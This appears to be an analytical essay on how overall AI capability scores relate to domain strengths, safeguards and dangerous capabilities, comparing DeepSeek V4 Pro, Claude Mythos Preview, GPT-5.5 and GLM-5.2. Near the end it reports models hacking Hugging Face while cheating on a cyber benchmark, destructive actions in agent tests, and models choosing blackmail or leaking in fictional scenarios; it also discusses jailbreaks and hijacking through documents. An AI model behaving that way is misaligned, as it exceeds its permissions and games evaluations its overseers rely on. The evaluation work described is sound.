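| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 90% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
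| | PUMaC 2024 | 93% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall estimate | | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 28 |

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the challenges. If the estimate drew on V4 Pro's overall capability, it pulled the score towards the typical level for a model of that capability and understated any unusual strength or weakness in cyber.

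Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro overall, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. V4 Pro nevertheless scored higher on all three maths benchmarks and about the same in science. Opus 4.6 led by 14 points in cyber, 16 on PortBench (where models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language) and 17 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

The largest of these leads, on ARC-AGI-2, is about twofold in odds, not threefold. Average scores understate the difference in odds on individual tasks because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a weaker model has a 90% chance on one task and 10% on another, for an average of 50%. Tripling its odds on both gives 96% and 25%, for an average of 61%, but the odds calculated from the averages rise by only about half. The table also includes only nine of the 16 benchmarks behind CAISI's overall scale.

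### Saturation, real strengths and tuning

The maths benchmarks were nearly too easy for all four models. Opus 4.6 had about four times the odds of GPT-5.4 mini overall, yet beat it by only 2 points on each maths test. V4 Pro's average lead over Opus 4.6 in maths was 2.7 points, and one question on a 40-question test is worth 2.5 points. V4 Pro's wins on all three tests are also weak evidence that it is better at maths. If two models were equally good and never tied, one or the other would win all three tests a quarter of the time.

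Saturation can also hide a real lead, because the better model can't get far ahead. Harder tests can show such a lead more clearly. According to the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop*, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 89.8% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, while Opus 4.6 scored 75.3%. V4 Pro also led on Apex Shortlist, another hard set, by 90.2% to 85.9%. DeepSeek was reporting on its own model, but the 14.5-point gap on IMOAnswerBench is too large to dismiss as a ceiling effect.

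DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also describes an uneven profile. V4 Pro ranked 23rd among human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and did very well at formal mathematics. But it trailed closed models on coding-agent tasks, which involve working through a software project in many steps. DeepSeek has little reason to invent a weakness in its own model, so the report supports the view that V4 Pro is better at self-contained problems than at long tasks.

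Part of the contrast, however, comes from Opus 4.6, which has the more unusual profile. V4 Pro's profile is much like that of GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall score is also similar. The two tie in cyber, differ by at most 3 points on each software and science benchmark, and differ by 3 to 7 points in maths. Opus 4.6 scored 2 points lower than GPT-5.4 mini on FrontierScience but 19 points higher on PortBench. Comparing V4 Pro only with Opus 4.6 would therefore exaggerate how unusual V4 Pro is.

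V4 Pro may also have done well on public benchmarks because its training data contained the questions (contamination) or because DeepSeek tuned it for that kind of test. CAISI included two benchmarks that guard against this: PortBench, which it has not published, and a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In software engineering, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained the model heavily for the public test.

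But GPT-5.4 mini trailed Opus 4.6 by 6 points on the first benchmark and 19 on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2 and 18. PortBench separates all of these models more widely, so DeepSeek's larger gap there is not evidence of a weakness specific to DeepSeek. The same check is impossible for ARC-AGI-2 because technical problems left GPT-5.4 mini without a score.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of V4 Pro's success in maths. The three maths contests in CAISI's table are from 2024 and 2025, so their questions could easily have been in the training data of a model released in April 2026. But DeepSeek also reported a score of 95.2% on a contest from February 2026, which left much less time for the questions to get into the data. Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% on that contest, so V4 Pro's lead disappeared, though a one-point difference on a nearly saturated test means little.

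Tuning is harder to rule out, because developers can train a model on a style of question without using the actual test questions. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. DeepSeek cites V4 Pro's good results on two tool-use tests, MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, as evidence that its abilities generalise, but developers can also prepare models for established tool-use tests. Saturation is enough to explain the small gaps in maths, but not the large gaps elsewhere. Given DeepSeek's own account of the model's weaknesses, a real difference in the models' strengths and weaknesses is a more plausible explanation for those large gaps than contamination.

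### Eight months or three to six

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and similar in capability to GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, estimated the gap at "approximately 3 to 6 months". The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger than that.

The two figures come from different mixtures of tasks. DeepSeek based its estimate on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI's equally weighted domains also include cyber and abstract reasoning. A model with an uneven profile can be four months behind on one mixture and eight on the other.

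CAISI also overstates its disagreement with DeepSeek. CAISI interprets DeepSeek's benchmark data as showing that V4 Pro performs as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but DeepSeek itself claimed less than that.

CAISI and DeepSeek also largely agree on individual scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. It got a lower score on SWE-bench Verified (74%, compared with DeepSeek's 80.6%), but says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and limits on the length of each attempt. Most of the dispute is therefore about which benchmarks to count. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to put in its report, while CAISI chose its suite before seeing the results, which prevented it from picking benchmarks that made V4 Pro look bad.

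The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the possibility that CAISI, as a US government body, has a political agenda, and notes that the gap looks roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index. Choosing benchmarks in advance doesn't fully answer the first concern, since an evaluator can still choose a suite that favours one side. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the domain weights. With CAISI's equal weights, Opus 4.6 averages 70.7% and V4 Pro 63.1%, a lead of 7.7 points before rounding. Without cyber and abstract reasoning, which have one benchmark each and together make up 40% of the weight, the lead falls to 2.4 points.

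The general ECI, an independent measure that includes almost no cyber benchmarks, still supports CAISI's overall ranking. V4 Pro scored 149.2, GPT-5.4 mini 149.3, GPT-5 150 and Opus 4.6 155.0. Epoch's trend line for the leading models passed 149.2 in July 2025, nine months before V4 Pro's release. V4 Pro's 90% interval of 147.5 to 151.2 corresponds to a lag of about 7.5 to 11 months, ignoring any error in the trend line.

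The lag also depends on the Chinese model being compared. By the same calculation, an updated V4 Pro released in August 2026 was about eight months behind, while Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in late November.

### How large a domain gap has to be

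Published margins of error allow a rough test of these gaps. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For a single software benchmark, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives margins of about 6 points for each model. The table compares that benchmark with the two overall scales:

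| Measure | Models | Margins | Gap needed | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ECI | Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro | ±1.6 and ±1.9 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| General ECI | Fable 5 and Opus 5 | ±3.2 and ±2.9 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| CAISI overall | Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro | ±27 and ±28 | 39 | 199 |
| CAISI overall | V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | ±28 and ±46 | 54 | 51 |
| APEX-SWE | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | ±6.2 and ±6.3 | 8.8 | 20.2 |
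| APEX-SWE | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | ±6.3 and ±6.5 | 9.1 | 4.5 |

(The ECI margins are half the width of Epoch's 90% intervals, and CAISI's are for 95% intervals.)

Domain scores should usually have wider margins of error than general ones, because they use fewer results. Epoch estimates the margins by repeatedly drawing a random sample from a model's benchmark results in the domain, with repeats allowed, and refitting its capability each time. It requires at least two benchmarks. With only two, half the samples contain one result twice, so the interval extends at least from one benchmark's estimate to the other's. If the two estimates happen to be close, the interval will be too narrow.

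If the margin of error on a domain score is 1.5 times the margin on the general score, the two scores would have to differ by about 3 points for Opus 4.6 and about 5 for Opus 5 before the difference could be treated as meaningful. This threshold is cautious because the two scores share some results, so part of their errors cancels out. Still, Opus 4.6's one-point gap in maths and Opus 5's two-point gap in software are both smaller than the margin on the general score alone. The stronger evidence for a Claude profile is that earlier generations repeatedly differed from their general scores in the same direction.

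CAISI gives no margins of error for individual benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 challenges, so if both models had attempted all of them, a cyber gap of more than about 8 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. V4 Pro attempted only some, but the 14-point gap would still be unlikely to be due to chance if it attempted more than about 50. For the other benchmarks, the 9-point margin from APEX-SWE is a rough guide. The gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are well above 9 points, while those on SWE-bench Verified and in science are below.

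Comparing a model's relative strengths across domains involves an even larger margin of error, because it means comparing two gaps. V4 Pro was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench and 2 points ahead on FrontierScience, so the two gaps differ by 18 points. If each gap has a margin of error of 9 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 13, so V4 Pro is probably weaker on PortBench than its FrontierScience score would suggest. It is less certain that this pattern holds for software engineering and science in general, because the difference is only 4 points on the other pair of benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond.

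## Whether overall scores reveal dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards

An overall score is a fairly good guide to how much dangerous knowledge a model has, at least when the models compared differ widely. It is a poorer guide to a sudden jump in one dangerous field, and almost no guide to whether a model will refuse to help a criminal. Much of the evidence is easier to understand if we separate capability from safeguards and behaviour.

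### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the best out of it. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse or running a separate filter over its answers. Behaviour is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, an agent might delete files nobody asked it to delete.

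In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The underlying capability is the same, but a member of the public could do much less harm with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5.

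An overall score can mix up a model's capabilities with the effects of its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its index on Fable 5, the safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most other evaluators got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to retry the task on the older model or count it as a failure. If 8% of equally weighted tasks counted as failures, the index could drop by up to 8 points even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

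CAISI deals with this by turning system-level safeguards off when it tests the leading American models' capabilities, and on when it tests the safeguards themselves. The models can still refuse requests as they were trained to, so some capability scores may be slightly low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore stronger evidence that a model has the capability than a low score is that it lacks it.

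### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They used the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks as an overall score, which accounted for 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer. These are some of the results:

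| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
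| WMDP, chemistry | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores in the top three rows improve as models become more capable, so a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied could be misused in this way.

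The WMDP rows are the best evidence that an overall score is informative about dangerous capabilities. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Its scoring is reversed, so the correlation of −0.86 for cyber knowledge means that more capable models tend to have more of this knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.74, so the overall score accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the models' ranks on cyber knowledge.

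The correlation would probably be much weaker among the leading models of a single year, because the models tested ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. The result is also limited because WMDP tests knowledge, and carrying out a long attack takes more than that.

The overall score was much less useful for predicting safeguards. On three sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), the correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. With 26 unrelated models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily arise by chance.

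The choice of metric can also determine whether a safety property seems to improve with capability. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, so it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second (lower is better). Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

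### Newer tests of safety scores

Later studies also find that safety has several parts. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' safety abilities and fitted the data badly (RMSEA 0.32). Three factors explained 77% and fitted well by the comparative fit index (0.97).

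They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01), and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A plain average of the benchmarks would partly cancel out these two tendencies, just as models A and B tied at 65. The names describe the factors only loosely, though, because the truthfulness factor rests on just two benchmarks, and one of them tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

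*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it uses, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 when the study covered nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small samples.

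In the same study, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored about 33% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. But on AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks, Haiku scored 0.81 for safety and Mixtral 0.24. The AgentHarm score is one minus the share of the harmful work that the agent completed, so an incompetent agent would look safe too. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tries to separate safety from incompetence in agents that operate phones. General capability correlated at just 0.24 with its measure of conditional safety, although with eight models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81.

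### Claude Mythos Preview and the Cyber ECI

The most disputed case of a dangerous jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to partners, mainly through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI. Epoch fits the cyber benchmarks together with those in the general index, then scores each model on its cyber results alone, as it does for mathematics and software engineering. It draws a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and calculates how much later the line would have reached a given model's score. For example, if the line rose 1.2 points a month, a model 8.4 points above it would be seven months ahead.

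Epoch's method stretches its domain scores to rise at the same pace as the general index. This weakness doesn't affect a lead stated in months, because stretching the scale raises the slope of the trend line and the model's height above it in the same proportion.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5, so both were probably above the trend. It is less certain that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. The estimates differ by 4 months, and if the errors are independent, combining the lower margin for Mythos Preview (4 months) with the upper margin for GPT-5.5 (2 months) gives a margin of about 4.5 months on that difference. Some of the errors probably cancel, which would narrow the margin, but Epoch's description of the result as unambiguous is a little strong.

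The mix of benchmarks also matters here. Epoch counts 34 added cyber benchmarks in its fuller documentation, and the fifteen sources give that total if every difficulty tier, every simulated network and both set-ups of OpenAI's hacking puzzles count separately. On that count, 15 of the 34 would be OpenAI's own internal simulations. OpenAI reports results on these for its own models, so they would affect GPT-5.5's score much more than Mythos Preview's.

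### The version of the model, and the index

Several evaluators tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before training was complete, and some people called the model unremarkable based on that version. Project Glasswing's partners received a stronger version in April. Epoch agrees that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5.

*How good is Mythos?* argues that the two models tied on all the evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend on a Microsoft benchmark. Epoch lists the Microsoft result under the early version and describes the benchmark as the only one in its collection that focuses explicitly on cyber defence, so the result is weak evidence about how well the April version can attack.

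Other comparisons used benchmarks that were nearly saturated. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport describes the rise from Opus 4.6's 66.6% to Mythos Preview's 83.1% on a well-known cyber benchmark as solid incremental progress. But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and the odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.5. On CyScenarioBench, where every model still fails most of the time, Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs and the later Opus 4.8 completed 17%.

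Another objection is that the model was only incrementally better than other recent models, as Marcus wrote a day after the announcement in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. This is hard to test against the ECI because the early version has no score on Epoch's general index, and Anthropic calculates its own version partly from internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, Anthropic's scores are not comparable with public ones.

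On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models, whose scores had risen by 13.6 points a year. This put it about five months ahead of the trend. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale and found a smaller jump, but his score for at least one older model doesn't match Epoch's.

Five months is well inside the 3-to-13-month interval for cyber. So the public evidence does not establish that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking for a model of its general level. Anyone who could see Anthropic's general index would have had warning of a jump, though not of what the model could now do with it. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's trend covers only its own models and Epoch's covers those of several developers.)

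### AISI's cyber trend

To measure progress, AISI estimates how long each task in a set of cyber challenges would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they are outliers or the start of a faster trend.

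The newest estimates are the least certain. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can show that it is beyond the trend but not by how much. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task so that old and new models remain comparable, but this makes the estimates understate what the latest models can do.

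AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Progress in software would therefore have been a reasonable guide to progress in hacking over that period, which is some evidence for the value of general scores.

The two versions of Mythos Preview differ more clearly on AISI's simulated networks. Attacking one of these, a corporate network, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the early version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had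 done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that benchmark conditions always differ to some extent from real use.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

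Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding unknown software flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks. The Cyber ECI mostly measures the latter skill, and Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

Real-world counts of published flaws may not fill this gap, because they can rise when far more people are searching, even if each search is no better than before. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations published about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before Mythos Preview was about 490. Some of that increase may come from more searching, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and OpenAI started a similar effort.

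Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is only partial evidence, because recognising a flaw in code already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines. A harder test is curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which then found one low-severity flaw and reported four that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools, although there may have been little left to find.

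Other users were more impressed. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers. XBOW, a security company, found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's report on the newer version. The odds in XBOW's chart work out to a roughly 92% chance of finding a flaw for Mythos Preview and 88% for GPT-5.5. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

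Epoch concludes, consistent with the evidence, that Mythos Preview made a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Fewer false alarms could still matter a great deal in practice, because people have to check every alarm.

### What a cyber score can hide

A cyber score is an average too, so it can hide differences within cybersecurity. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, includes two current cyber benchmarks:

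| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by about 5 points on the puzzles and trails it by 16.5 on ExploitBench. In a weighted average of the two, GPT-5.5 would come first only if the puzzles had more than 77% of the weight. An evaluator who ran only the puzzles would rank GPT-5.5 as better at hacking.

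The gap on ExploitBench is more reliable than the gap on the puzzles. The margins in the table are standard errors, so a lead on the puzzles needs to be about 7.6 points to be clearly more than chance, and GPT-5.5's is smaller. The lead on ExploitBench is more than five times the required 3 points. However, ExploitBench covers 41 flaws, all in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. CAISI's margins are also about as wide as they would be if each of the 16 stages scored for each flaw were a separate test. The stages build on one another, so the true margins are probably wider.

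XBOW also rated Mythos Preview unevenly: good or excellent at detecting flaws, but only fair at judging which threats matter and mediocre at judging whether commands are safe to run. A buyer who wanted the model to supervise other agents would learn little from its Cyber ECI.

### GLM-5.2's capabilities and safeguards

An overall score can understate a dangerous capability, as it did for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's assessment, it matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, but in cyber it matched the newer Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, that two-month difference would make the tasks about a third longer.

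That difference is modest and may be within the margin of error. The contrast with software engineering is sharper. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI built, although CAISI rates the two as level in cyber. AISI used its own methods and reached a compatible result, finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

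Neither lag measures safeguards, on which CAISI's results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten agentic exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese ones. It resisted hijacking through documents or emails better than other open-weight models, but less well than the closed American ones. Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

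For an open-weight model, all these results describe only the version that people download. Anyone who runs it on their own computers can remove its refusals. Its capability is therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it, while its safeguards matter more for casual misuse. For a closed model such as Fable 5, the developer controls access, so safeguards can limit the risk from a capability that looks alarming in the overall score.

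### Biology

There is much less public evidence about dangerous biological capabilities. Epoch's domain indexes cover mathematics, software engineering and cyber, but not biology. A public test of the most dangerous biology could help someone do harm, and laboratory trials are slower and more expensive than running a model on a computer.

The available evidence points towards growing capability in biology. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus with AI as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology procedures. Together with the strong WMDP correlation, these results make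 it reasonable to treat a rising overall score as a warning of biological risk.

The warning is too general to settle disputes about a single model. Marcus, quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*, said that Mythos Preview was "not even better at biology than the last model". But *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on the model, describes a trial of virology plans with fewer critical failures for Mythos Preview (4.3) than for Opus 4.6 (6.6). This result comes from the developer and covers one kind of task, so it casts doubt on Marcus's claim more than it measures the model's biological ability.

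CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 don't fill the gap, because that test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. A model with weak safeguards and poor knowledge could look worse on it than one that knows far more but refuses to answer.

### Behaviour in more capable models

General capability also poorly predicts how safely a model behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose harmful actions, and their safety on this test had a correlation of only about 0.10 with their LMArena ratings. Safety was weakest in the domains of cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself).

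*HarmProfile* (2026) seems to contradict *PropensityBench*, finding that more highly rated models produced harmful content that was both more severe and more varied. The results probably differ because *HarmProfile* measured what models can produce, while *PropensityBench* measured what they choose to do. Even so, *HarmProfile* found that different models' risks were concentrated in different categories of harm, which an overall safety score would hide.

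A company's more capable models don't reliably behave better either. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to particular people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 lower for avoiding harm. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. General knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with safety, a borderline result for 21 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes similar findings from several benchmarks as preliminary.

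A model that behaves better can still be more dangerous. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos Preview posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, because its rare failures could do more damage. The rate fell about 31-fold, so the average failure would have to be more than 31 times as harmful to raise the expected harm per test. Such an increase is hard to reach through ordinary mistakes but easier for a model that can break into computer networks.

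In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. Epoch notes that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested leading models were capable of this kind of attack. The benchmark scores could not have shown that the models would try it without being asked.

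## What to report alongside an overall score

Evaluators should choose what to report alongside an overall score based on the decision readers have to make. Tracking ten years of progress requires one scale that covers old and new models, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs separate results for hacking and biology.

### Matching the report to the decision

Overall scores are best suited to tracking long-run trends. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so few can be used to compare old models with new ones. An index makes this comparison possible by linking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024.

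A general factor also gives steadier trends than raw benchmark scores do. *AI Cartography* measured how consistently scores rise with model size across different groups of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The consistency was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw benchmark scores.

Even a trend can mislead if the benchmark suite covers a narrow range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up in AI capabilities may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

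An overall score is also reasonable for a rough comparison, or when a model has too few results to support anything more detailed, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model for a particular job. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were only 2.8 points apart on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to R&D World. But Mythos Preview led by about 9 points on SWE-bench Pro, a software repair test, and by about 21 on another software repair test that includes screenshots and diagrams. The two tied at about 94% on graduate-level science questions, though the test may be too easy to separate models that score this high.

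An overall score can mislead people about a specific risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model performs close to Opus 4.8 but is much less able to perform cybersecurity tasks than the company's Opus models. A regulator who knew only that the two models perform similarly overall would overestimate the risk of hacking from Sonnet 5.

### How developers and the EU use single numbers

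Anthropic uses its index mainly to warn of faster AI development. In the Mythos Preview system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen.

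A single jump can produce the same ratio as a lasting acceleration. Suppose scores usually rise by one point a month, and a model released four months after the last one gains ten points instead of four. The ratio is then 2.5. If later models go back to gaining a point a month, the pace hasn't changed, and scores are just six points higher than the old trend would have put them. Anthropic concluded in the Mythos 5.1 system card that something like this had happened.

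The ratio also can't show what caused a jump. Anthropic investigated whether AI models were speeding up their own development, and concluded from interviews with staff that human research explained the gains it could identify. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check this. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power.

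Anthropic sets separate thresholds for decisions about dangerous capabilities. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 help with new ones. Another threshold, for AI research, applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress.

The system card for Mythos 5.1 shows how much judgement these thresholds involve. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, passing the 0.80 mark on both. It scored 0.58 on a virology test with pictures, where human experts averaged 0.22, but fell well short on a third kind of test. No benchmark score settled the CB-1 or CB-2 decision. Anthropic still treated the model as CB-1, and decided against CB-2 largely because expert testers found that it rarely had new ideas and gave overly optimistic plans.

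The index was supporting evidence in the decision about AI research. Mythos 5.1 scored close to the recent trend, which Anthropic took as evidence against further acceleration. But METR, which tested the model before release, found results consistent with an above-trend increase in some skills relevant to AI research. The model did especially well at speeding up the training of a small language model, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it for tasks like this. It did worse than experts on tasks that needed more judgement. Even so, an index on its usual trend doesn't rule out a jump in a narrower field.

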